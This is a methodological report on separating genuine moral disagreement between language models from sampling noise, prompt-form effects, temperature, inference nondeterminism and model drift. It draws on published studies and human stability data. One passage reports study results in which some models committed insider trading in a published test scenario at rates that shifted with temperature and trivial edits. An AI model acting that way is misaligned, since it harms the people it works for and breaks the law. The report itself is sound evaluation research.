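# Separating Genuine Moral Disagreement Between Language Models from Prompt Sensitivity and Noise

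## What it means for two models to disagree

In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "yes" to pulling the lever in 14% of replies to one wording of the question and in 99 to 100% of replies to two others, according to *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026).

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for moral advice, and researchers study the moral judgments of the large language models behind them roughly as psychologists study those of people: they describe a case, ask which course is right, and record the answer. Many then compare models and report that one is, say, more utilitarian or more forgiving than another. These researchers assume that a difference in answers reflects a difference in judgment. That assumption needs support, because how often GPT-4o gives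 a particular answer to a single problem can vary by more than 80 percentage points. Two models can answer differently because of chance, wording, the order of the options or a refusal, even when their judgments, if they have any, are the same.

### Answers as random draws

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software around it picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The model therefore determines a probability distribution over possible replies to any question, and each reply is one random draw from that distribution. If the probabilities are 80% for "yes" and 20% for "no", about one user in five will get "no". If two identical copies of that model are asked once each, their answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

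A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score $z_i$, and the temperature $T$ enters when the software turns scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose a one-word answer splits 80/20 at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$ the split becomes 94/6, at $T = 2$ it becomes 67/33, and as $T$ approaches zero the likelier answer comes out every time. A low temperature therefore hides a divided distribution without making it any less divided: at zero, a model at 51/49 and a model at 99/1 look equally sure. (If the model writes out its reasoning first, temperature acts on every token of the reasoning, and this simple arithmetic no longer gives the split in the final answer.)

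*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveys language models on moral cases, including one in which a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help end her life, and the child can assist or refuse. In this report, a *dilemma* is a single moral case like this one, with a fixed set of facts, given to every model under comparison. A *form* is one way of asking about the dilemma, including the wording, option order, labels and answer format. Forms are *equivalent* when they pose the same moral question, so that a judge with a settled view would answer them alike. A *run* is one repetition of the same form with the same model and settings, and the model's answer in that run is its *verdict*. The model's *stance* is its tendency towards one side of the dilemma, averaged over equivalent forms and repeated runs. Researchers can observe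 verdicts directly but have to estimate stances from them.

### Putting a stance into symbols

Scherrer and colleagues supplied the notation that much later work builds on. Write $x$ for the dilemma, $a$ for one of its actions and $p_\theta$ for the model. The *action likelihood* is the probability that the model's reply, however it phrases it, comes down in favour of $a$:

$$p_\theta(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p_\theta(s \mid x)$$

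Here $s$ is a possible reply and $c(a)$ is the set of all replies that mean $a$, so "B", "I refuse" and "I refuse to assist in suicide" all count as refusal. Nobody can list every reply, so Scherrer and colleagues sampled several, sorted them into actions with matching rules, and calculated the proportion for each action.

The *marginal action likelihood* does for questions what the action likelihood does for replies. It averages over a set $\mathcal{Z}$ of equivalent forms $z$, each with a weight $p(z)$:

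$$p_\theta(a \mid \mathcal{Z}(x)) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} p_\theta(a \mid z(x))\, p(z)$$

With equal weights, this is a stance as defined above. The analyst must choose the weights because no one knows how often each way of asking a moral question naturally occurs. Different weights can change the result.

Two more quantities describe how firm the answers are. *Action entropy* measures uncertainty:

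$$H_\theta[A \mid x] = -\sum_{a} p_\theta(a \mid x) \log p_\theta(a \mid x)$$

With two actions and logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for a model that always picks the same one, about 0.7 for an 80/20 split and 1 for an even split. *Question-form consistency* measures how little the distribution moves from form to form:

$$\text{QF-C} = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}|} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(A \mid z(x)) \,\|\, \bar{p}\big)$$

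KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and $\bar{p}$ is the average distribution over all the forms. A score of 1 means that every form produces the same distribution.

An average should be reported with the consistency score because models can have the same average for different reasons. In a hypothetical example, model P splits 50/50 between assisting and refusing under each of six forms, while model Q always picks whichever action comes first, and refusal comes first in three of the six. Both have a marginal action likelihood of 0.5 and a marginal entropy of 1, but P has a consistency of 1 and Q has a consistency of 0. P is undecided about assisted suicide, whereas Q responds only to the order of the options and has no stance in any useful sense. When the forms are weighted equally, marginal entropy equals the average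 entropy within forms plus the variation between them, which is one minus the consistency score.

### The 2023 survey

Scherrer and colleagues collected their answers in May and June 2023, so the results do not cover current models. They surveyed 28 models from seven companies, from an 80-million-parameter Google model up to GPT-4. In 687 low-ambiguity dilemmas, one action was plainly better (a driver slows down for a pedestrian, or accelerates and hits them), and a majority of three human annotators had to confirm it. In 680 high-ambiguity dilemmas, such as the dying mother's request, each action had something against it. They posed each dilemma in six forms, using three templates with the actions in both orders. The templates asked the model to choose A or B, to repeat the option it preferred, or to say yes or no to preferring one action over the other. They sampled each model at temperature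 1, with five replies per form for the low-ambiguity dilemmas and ten for the high-ambiguity ones.

Most models put most of their probability on the commonsense action in the easy cases, and most were uncertain in the hard ones. Three small OpenAI models looked unsure about easy cases, but the consistency score showed that they answered firmly under each form and that their answers changed with the template and the order, much as Model Q's does. Some small models from Google and the BigScience project also looked unsure, and they were unsure under every form.

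The survey also produced an early candidate for real disagreement. Scherrer and colleagues took the models that passed their thresholds for certainty and consistency and correlated their marginal action likelihoods across the hard dilemmas. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 correlated with one another at 0.75 or more. None of the four correlated above 0.28 with any model in a second group of open-source models and two models from the company AI21. Scherrer and colleagues guessed that training on human preferences had given the first group its shared leanings. There is only weak evidence that question form played no part in the split, since three English templates are a small sample of the ways to ask. They also instructed the models not to refuse, and entered 0.5 wherever a model gave no valid answer under a question form, which treats missing answers as indifference. *From Stability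 to Inconsistency* (2025) later reused the action likelihood on dilemmas with six possible actions, and again several phrasings exposed inconsistencies that a single phrasing would have missed.

### Three conditions for a moral disagreement

A researcher can say that two models disagree morally only if both answered the same question and their stances differ by more than each model's own stance varies. The difference must also persist across equivalent forms of the question.

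Two models disagree only if they give conflicting answers to the same question. Researchers can easily take this condition for granted because studies usually send every model identical text. But "Should I pull the lever?" asks for advice, while "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" asks for an assessment, and a person can coherently call an act permissible without recommending it. Pooling answers to these two questions, or comparing one model's answer to the first with another's answer to the second, therefore mixes different kinds of judgment. Even when the text is identical, a verdict from one model and a refusal from another don't amount to disagreement, because the refusal makes no claim that could contradict the verdict.

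*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) compares four models' verdicts on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Pairs of models gave different verdicts in 23 to 37% of cases, while a model given the same text again changed its verdict in only 4 to 13%, so the models differed by more than this noise. But when the researchers moved the instructions to another part of the prompt, or asked for the explanation before the verdict, a model's own verdicts changed in about 23% of cases. This figure is not strictly comparable because it comes from a smaller sample with extra weight on contested verdicts. It is still close enough to the gap between models that a comparison using only one prompt format cannot show whether the models disagree morally or are reacting to the format.

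Persistence requires the gap between two models to hold across forms, but each model's own answers can vary. If reversing the options moves one model's probability of refusing from 0.9 to 0.8 and another's from 0.6 to 0.5, the gap stays at 0.3. The gap between Model Q and a model that refuses with probability 0.9 under every form does not persist. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.9, an apparent disagreement of 0.4, but the gap is not 0.4 under any of the six forms. The steady model is 0.1 less likely to refuse than Model Q under three forms and 0.9 more likely under the other three.

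### Is there a stance to measure?

All this assumes that a model has a view that the forms reveal, well or badly. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call the corresponding assumption about cultural values "stability", meaning that the alignment a survey measures is a property of the model and not an artifact of the survey's design. Researchers disagree about whether a similar assumption holds for moral verdicts.

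Van Nuenen and Sachdeva think that "moral scaffolding", meaning the task's labels, ordering and instructions, largely determines whom a model blames, even when the moral evidence stays the same. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, states the concern in terms of measurement theory, where a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the thing being tested and changes in that attribute cause changes in the score. Regular scores alone don't establish either condition, and Lin calls regularities that researchers mistake for psychological facts "measurement phantoms". If moral stances are such phantoms, averaging over prompt forms will not help, because the average reflects only the analyst's choice of forms.

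Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, challenge the use of averaging. They had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse, for pairs drawn from seven kinds of violation, at six levels of severity and in both presentation orders. They then checked whether each set of choices fitted a ranking. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 sets. Yet when they averaged across severity levels and orders, four of the five models appeared to have clear and nearly identical rankings, and for three of those models the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. Not all of this is evidence against models having a stance, because a more severe betrayal is a different dilemma, not another form of the same one. A ranking also counted as changed even if only two of the seven violations swapped places.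 But presentation order changes only the form of a dilemma, so its effect is a good reason to distrust any average reported without its spread.

The broadest evidence that test format can produce differences between models comes from outside morality. For *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave personality and risk tests to 56 models. The personality test mixes items such as "I worry about things" with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". An anxious respondent agrees with the first and rejects the second, while a respondent with a habit of agreeing accepts both. Average scores on the two kinds of item correlate at −0.69 to −0.82 across people, but at 0.61 to 0.81 across models. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90% of the variation between models on this test to response habits, compared with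 9 to 16% in humans. Most of the 56 were open-source models of modest size, and answers to concrete dilemmas may depend less on response habits than self-descriptions do. Still, these results indicate that differences between models can be large and systematic while having little to do with the trait a test is meant to measure.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) addresses similar worries and infers a stable disposition from agreement among a model's answers. Separate calls to a model share no memory, so if the answers agree across rating scales, wordings and reversed questions, Huang reasons that something lasting in the model must produce the agreement. The models' graded ratings did agree with their free-text decisions, with a median correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas. This is good evidence that a model reliably leans one way on one dilemma and the other way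 on another. But it does not show that different models use the rating scale in the same way, as Huang acknowledges, so a rating of 0.4 from one model and 0.6 from another need not be a disagreement.

Unstable answers alone do not rule out genuine disagreement between models, because people's answers are unstable too. Classical test theory writes an observed score as $X = T + E$, a true score plus error. In Zaller and Feldman's 1992 model, described in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a survey answer is an average over whatever considerations the respondent happens to sample at that moment. Under either model, repeated asking can reveal a stable tendency behind the answers. Sometimes, though, no such tendency exists. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites the "non-attitudes" of survey research, where the same people gave essentially random answers when asked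 the same question months apart. Irrelevant details can also sway both models and people. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that inserting irrelevant images or stories shifted some models' judgments by 30% or more, and it builds on experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls swayed human judgments.

A stance also does not require conscious conviction. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism, the philosophical view that to believe or desire something is to have suitable dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, use "belief" in a similarly modest sense, in which a model believes something insofar as treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict what it does. On either account the dispute becomes a question about prediction,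 and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) frames it as a test of whether a model's outputs fit one underlying state from which its other outputs can be predicted.

It would therefore favour a form-independent stance if a researcher could estimate the stance from some forms of a question and correctly predict the model's verdicts under others, including forms that reverse the order of the options, their labels or the direction of the question. If the prediction fails, or if the model picks whichever option is listed first, the format determined the answer. Himmelreich treats a stable disposition as a hypothesis that agreement across wordings would support, but concedes that the trolley data cannot rule out the rival reading that models simply construct answers in context.

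*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports mixed results from a related test, based on the reasoning that a model which prefers A to B should also prefer a strengthened A to B. The researchers wrote 100 statements in seven strengths each and compared them with 30 fixed alternatives. On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the resulting curves never fell as strength increased, though this is a strict test because one small dip fails a curve. Strength did help predict held-out choices. A fitted model distinguished chosen from unchosen options with a score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 after the researchers shuffled the strength labels. The language models' choices therefore tended to follow strength, but less consistently than a settled set of values would require.

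Models may differ in how sensitive they are to presentation order. In the experiment by Wasson and colleagues, GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders at three of the six severity levels, DeepSeek at one, and the other three models at none.

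## Random variation between repeated runs

As the 80/20 example showed, two identical copies of a model sometimes disagree by chance alone. For two different models, the same arithmetic separates disagreement due to chance from disagreement due to a difference between them.

### The disagreement identity

Suppose that one model says "yes" to a dilemma with probability $p$ and another with probability $q$, and that each answers the same form once, independently of the other. They differ if the first says "yes" and the second "no", or the other way round:

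$$D = p(1-q) + q(1-p) = p + q - 2pq$$

By the same reasoning, two runs of the first model differ with probability $2p(1-p)$ and two runs of the second with probability $2q(1-q)$. These are the models' self-disagreement rates, and their average is $\bar{S} = p + q - p^2 - q^2$. Subtracting it from $D$ leaves

$$D - \bar{S} = p^2 + q^2 - 2pq = (p-q)^2$$

The excess of disagreement over average self-disagreement is therefore exactly the square of the gap between the two probabilities.

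If $p = q = 0.6$, the models have identical tendencies but still differ 48% of the time when each is asked once. If $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.7$, they differ only 34% of the time. Their self-disagreement rates are 18% and 42%, which average 30%, so the excess disagreement between them is 4 percentage points. A study that ranked these two pairs of models by raw disagreement would put them in the wrong order, because the pair with the real difference disagrees less often.

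Because the excess is the square of the gap, a moderate difference in tendency produces only a small excess. An excess of 4 percentage points, or 0.04, corresponds to a gap of 0.2, its square root. For a set of dilemmas, a researcher can subtract the average self-disagreement from the average disagreement between models and take the square root. This gives the root mean square of the gap, which measures its typical size but not its direction. The subtraction matters less for steady models, such as those that changed 4 to 13% of their verdicts on a rerun in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's forum data.

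The comparison has to use the average of the two models' self-disagreement rates. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$, the models differ from each other 42% of the time, while the second model differs from itself 48% of the time. Someone who checked only the second model would attribute all the disagreement to random variation, even though $p$ and $q$ differ by 0.3.

With more than two possible verdicts, the excess is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$, where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the two models' probabilities of giving verdict $k$. In every version, the researcher needs at least two runs of the same form from each model. Comparing a model with itself in this way is a *null comparison*, since the true difference is zero.

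### An example from ambiguous return policies

Few studies report both kinds of disagreement. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) does so for shop returns, which are not a moral matter but leave similar room for judgment. It is based on Amazon's return policy, which accepts items in "unused" condition without defining the term. The researchers prepared 40 return requests that involved ambiguities like this, paired each with ten simulated customers, and had four models play the customer service agent in all 400 scenarios. The seven possible outcomes included a full refund, a denial and a referral to a human. All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and each reached a different one in 13.3%.

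Borkakoty and colleagues then ran each model three times on 98 of the scenarios. Two runs of the same model agreed 69.5% of the time for GPT-4.1, 46.7% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6, 34.2% for GPT-5 and 28.6% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. They compared these rates with the 4.2%, but the figures are not comparable because four answers are less likely to all match than two. If a model chose each of two outcomes half the time, two runs would match 50% of the time, but four runs would all match only 12.5% of the time.

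A fair comparison of two models subtracts their average rate of self-disagreement from the rate at which they disagree with each other. On the same 98 scenarios, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 disagreed 78.9% of the time. Their self-disagreement rates of 30.5% and 65.8% average about 48%, which leaves an excess of about 31 points. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.6 disagreed 58.3% of the time, of which about 16 points are excess. These models do tend towards different resolutions, but more than half of the apparent disagreement in each pair would remain even if they did not. Borkakoty and colleagues remark that rerunning any of the three less consistent models is nearly as unpredictable as consulting a different one.

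Two features of the design affect how far these rates generalise. First, the researchers ran one model three times on each of 60 candidate requests, then kept all 35 on which the outcome varied and only five of the other 25, so the benchmark favours cases that produce self-disagreement. Second, the simulated customer was itself a language model with random sampling, so two runs of the same scenario could involve different conversations. This raises both self-disagreement and cross-model disagreement. The subtraction is still valid, but it compares each model's outcomes averaged over the conversations it might have had.

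A smaller repeat used 100 airline scenarios and a policy derived from Ryanair's. Across three runs, GPT-4.1's outcome varied in 16 scenarios and GPT-5's in 46, while the two models chose different outcomes in 47%. When three runs are not unanimous, two or all three pairs differ, so two runs of the same model disagreed, on average, in 11 to 16% of scenarios for GPT-4.1 and 31 to 46% for GPT-5. Disagreement between the models exceeded the average of those two rates by 16 to 26 points. However, half of GPT-5's variable scenarios stopped varying once the researchers merged outcome labels that meant nearly the same thing. They do not say whether they counted the 47% before or after merging, so some of the excess may come from different labels for nearly the same outcome.

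Average scores can hide this variation. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a language model judged a fixed set of answers to a fixed set of prompts. Rerunning the judge unchanged moved the overall score by about one point but altered the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts, because random changes in opposite directions cancel in an average. One run through the dilemmas can therefore be enough to report a model's overall rate of "yes" answers, but identifying which dilemmas two models disagree on requires repeated runs.

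### Why temperature zero is not a cure

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, in principle eliminates self-disagreement, but it also changes what the researcher measures. Suppose that two models give one-word answers and say "yes" with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. At temperature 1 they disagree with each other about half the time, only 0.04 of a percentage point more often than each disagrees with itself. At temperature zero the first always says "yes" and the second always says "no", so a negligible difference appears as complete, repeatable disagreement. Temperature zero can just as easily hide a large difference, because a nearly undecided model and a nearly certain one can give identical answers.

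Hosted models, which run on a company's servers, also do not reliably repeat themselves at temperature zero. Most of the measurements come from studies of models that grade or compare texts, which, like models asked moral questions, give a verdict on a fixed question. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which these judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature helps some models more than others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering it from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and was still 50% on one question. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated essay scores to the sampling temperature, depending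 on the judge.

Newer models also differ in how consistently they repeat their own judgments. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models regrade 15 answers to a Thai bar exam three times at temperature zero. It measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877. Even at temperature zero, a comparison of Claude with GPT-5.4 Pro would need to measure how often GPT-5.4 Pro disagrees with itself.

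*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports repeated runs of a published test of whether a model will engage in insider trading. Across six batches of 300 runs, violation rates varied by 3 to 10 percentage points, and lowering the temperature did not reduce this variation. A spread of this size is unremarkable, since chance alone should separate the highest and lowest of six such batches by about 7 points if the true rate is 50%. Changing the temperature had a much larger effect, shifting one model's violation rate by up to 48 points, although Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature. Two studies that use different temperatures can therefore report different moral behaviour from the same model.

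### Where the remaining variation comes from

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 when it is added to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A language model computes its token scores from very long sums. A common explanation is that the processors sharing this work finish in an unpredictable order, so the order of the additions can vary between runs.

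Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He, rejects that explanation. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same graphics chip gave exactly the same result. The variation comes from batch size. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. Each batch size gives a repeatable result, but the results differ slightly between sizes. Users cannot see or control how busy the server is, so the small changes in the scores look random to them.

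He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". He then rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and received 1,000 identical replies. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, accept this diagnosis in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) and have built their own deterministic mode. They also mention a second cause, the reuse of stored calculations when prompts share a beginning.

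On moral questions, rounding can therefore change a one-word verdict only when the two answers are almost tied. A model that reasons at length before answering generates hundreds of tokens, and a near-tie at any of them can change the rest of the argument. Setting the temperature to zero should therefore be less effective at preventing variation in models that reason first. Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can remove this variation, but the model runs more slowly. In a test by Thinking Machines, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved deterministic software. Researchers who reach a model through a company's servers usually can't remove the variation and have to measure it instead.

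### Changes over time

Thinking Machines notes that the deterministic software may return different values on a different graphics chip or with a different version of the software library, so a company that moves a model to new hardware can change some of its answers without altering the model. Answers can also change if the company compresses the model to make it cheaper to run or edits the hidden instructions that precede the user's question. The largest possible change is replacing the model itself without changing its name. In one case, GPT-4o's answers shifted over nine days (see the section on refusals).

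Drift of this kind is a more serious problem than rerun noise because extra runs do not average it out. If researchers question one model in March and another in June, any change that either company made in between becomes part of the apparent difference between the models. Researchers can check for drift with the disagreement identity, which also applies to one model at two dates. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability 0.8 in March and 0.6 in June. Pairs of runs from the same month differ 40% of the time on average, and pairs from different months differ 44% of the time. The increase of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 shift in probability.

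Researchers can limit drift by alternating between models within the same period and by repeating some of the dilemmas at the end. They can also request a dated version where the company offers one, as Borkakoty and colleagues did with "gpt-5-2025-08-07". This guards against the model being replaced, but not necessarily against changes in the equipment that runs it.

### Test and retest in six chatbots

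Psychologists measure stability by giving the same test more than once. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, did this with GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V-3. Each chatbot rated the wrongness of 90 briefly described acts on a five-point scale, five times within five hours. Each act was meant to violate one of six moral "foundations", such as care, loyalty or sanctity.

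Their main measure, the intraclass correlation, is roughly the share of the variation in single ratings that comes from differences between the acts rather than between repeats. It ranged from 0.51 for Gemini to 0.77 for GPT-4. They also report Cronbach's alpha, which ranged from 0.84 to 0.94. Alpha is higher because here it describes the average of five ratings, and averaging reduces noise. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of five converts 0.51 to 0.84 and 0.77 to 0.94, so the two measures carry the same information. The intraclass correlation is the relevant one for a study that asks each question once.

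Stability also depended on the subject. The correlation was between 0.60 and 0.90 for violations of sanctity, while Gemini's was 0.05 for loyalty. Gemini's low correlation could arise even if it did not rate disloyalty at random. If a model rates all the disloyal acts as about equally wrong, the ratings vary little between acts, and small random changes in them will largely determine the correlation.

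These figures do not isolate random variation either. Oliver and colleagues presented the acts in a different order each time, within one long conversation, so each rating followed a different set of earlier answers. Because this changed the form of the task, some of the instability may be a form effect. They report setting the temperature to zero, but they used the public chat websites, which generally offer no such setting, so the chatbots may have been sampling at their usual temperature.

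### How stable are people?

People also change their answers to moral questions. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, using a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not". Six to eight days later, the same people rated the same dilemmas with the characters' names changed, and 49% of the ratings changed. In 14% of cases the person switched sides, and in another 11% they moved onto or off the neutral midpoint. The rate of switching ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma.

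The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66, in the middle of the chatbots' range, but the two statistics measure different things. The human figure measures whether people who object more than others to a particular act still object more a week later. The chatbot figure measures whether one model keeps rating the same acts as worse than other acts. Studying disagreement between models requires the first kind of stability, which a high chatbot figure does not guarantee.

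In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney and repeated some of the cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks, which makes it possible to compare disagreement within and between people. In their second study, with 52 people, answers to the easy cases were at least 99% stable. In one hard case, the group chose the first patient 52.9% of the time, and individuals kept to their own more frequent choice 86.4% of the time. With a split that even, two people picked at random would disagree about half the time. Two answers from one person who departs from their usual choice 13.6% of the time would differ about a quarter of the time. Disagreement between people therefore exceeds disagreement within a person by around 25 percentage points, so people really do differ about this case, even though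 their individual answers are not fully reliable.

A second analysis by Boerstler and colleagues appears to support the opposite conclusion. They fitted a statistical model to each person's choices and used it to predict that person's decision in every possible case. Predictions from different sessions of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, and predictions for different people agreed about 74% of the time, a gap the researchers call surprisingly small. The comparison probably understates how much people differ, because each within-person model was fitted to only one session, while the between-person models used all of a participant's sessions and so had less error. When the researchers applied the session-by-session procedure to a perfectly consistent set of rules, agreement was still only about 88%.

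People may also change their answers for good reasons, in which case instability is not noise. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for this by testing 241 of their participants a third time. Those who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again, and only about a sixth of the changes came from people who reported changing their minds through reflection or discussion. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people through three to five sessions of kidney decisions. Participants changed 6 to 20% of their answers, with more changes in cases with more trade-offs. Some relied on fewer considerations over time, but Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices alone whether these people had settled on what mattered to them or grown tired.

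This ambiguity does not arise when an unchanged language model answers the same form in separate conversations. The second run has no access to the first, so the model cannot have reconsidered its answer between runs.

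## Wording, narration and task instructions

Rerunning the same prompt shows how much a model's verdicts vary without any change in wording. Researchers can then alter the prompt while keeping the moral question fixed. The *flip rate* is the share of verdicts that change after a particular alteration, and any change beyond the variation seen in reruns is a *form effect*. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured flip rates for small edits to the text, changes of narrator, and changes to the instructions around the dilemma.

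### Altering the Reddit posts

Their 2,939 dilemmas are posts from January to March 2025 on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. The models chose among the forum's five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or there is too little information to say.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. Three were surface edits that deleted an inessential sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. Two changed the point of view. The other six inserted a sentence meant to push the blame one way, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts. The researchers compared each verdict with the same model's most common verdict over three runs of the original post.

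Two reviewers audited 100 of the rewritten posts. Both found the core conflict intact in all 100, and 94 passed every check. The reviewers were much less reliable at spotting unintended changes. One noticed them in 19 posts and the other in 8, but they disagreed about 25 posts. Both therefore flagged only one of the same posts, which is about what chance alone would produce. The audit makes gross errors unlikely but provides little evidence about subtle ones.

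### Surface edits

Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat this as roughly the level of noise, because the models disagreed with themselves on 4 to 13% of posts. But that range counts every post on which three runs were not unanimous. When three runs split two to one, only two of the three pairs differ, so two single runs would disagree about two-thirds as often, or 2.6% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 8.9% for DeepSeek. Surface edits flipped 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 8.2% of DeepSeek's. Rerun noise could account for all of DeepSeek's flips but only about a third of GPT-4.1's, which leaves a real but small effect on GPT-4.1 of about five verdicts in a hundred.

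Trivial edits can matter much more in other scenarios. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* applied nine kinds of morally irrelevant edits to its insider-trading test, with 300 runs of each version. Four models' violation rates changed a lot. The other three never committed a violation in 27,000 trials, which could mean that they reliably avoid insider trading or that they learned in training to refuse this published scenario.

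### A change of narrator

Rewriting posts from a different point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, ranging from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen. The rate was well above the noise for every model. For 37.9% of the posts, the verdict did not change under surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed.

It is less clear that the change of narrator caused the flips. The original posts are already in the first person. One of the two rewrites kept the "I" but removed the traces of Reddit, so that "Am I the asshole?" became "Am I at fault?", and it flipped 21.3% of verdicts. The other told the story in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person", and flipped 27.3%. Both also reworded the question and changed the answer labels, for example from "You're the Asshole" to "At_Fault". Most of the effect therefore appeared without any change of narrator, and the third-person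 version added only six percentage points. The new vocabulary may itself affect verdicts, since a person can be at fault for a small lapse without being an asshole.

Some separate evidence suggests that grammatical person makes a difference. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) asked models to adopt a moral outlook and then answer a political questionnaire. With a utilitarian outlook, the models' political positions moved by an average distance of 5.37 when the prompt used the third person and 3.67 when it used the first.

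### Changes in the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied the task instructions on a sample of 1,200 posts. The sample was split equally between original and rewritten versions, and equally among four of the five possible verdicts, based on the verdict GPT-4.1 had given each post. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation, and a second prompt asked for the explanation first. A third moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the task before the user's text. A fourth gave the post with no instructions, and another language model sorted the resulting advice into verdicts.

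On the 100 unaltered posts in the sample, asking for the explanation first and using the system prompt each changed about 23% of verdicts. Those two alternatives differed from each other in 28.0% of cases. Over the whole sample, the three structured prompts agreed 67.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). According to the abstract, a model's verdict matched across all three protocols in only 35.7% of cases. That figure appears to count the prompt without instructions as one of the three, because the three structured prompts agreed 59 to 68% of the time, depending on the model, according to an appendix.

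The results without instructions are the least reliable. They differed from the standard verdicts 55% of the time, but some of these apparent differences must be sorting errors, because the model that sorted the advice agreed with one human annotator on only 48% of a validation sample and with another on only 56%.

The structured results have weaknesses too. The researchers do not report how often a plain rerun would have changed the verdicts in this sample, which favours contested cases. The system prompt also defined the verdicts in fewer words, so the instructions changed in wording as well as position. Even so, flip rates above 20% in models as steady as GPT-4.1 and Claude are hard to attribute to reruns alone, though Claude's rates were lower, at 13% and 11%.

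Extended reasoning made verdicts only slightly more consistent across prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured prompts in 67.8% of cases without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it. For DeepSeek, the figures were 58.6% and 61.3%.

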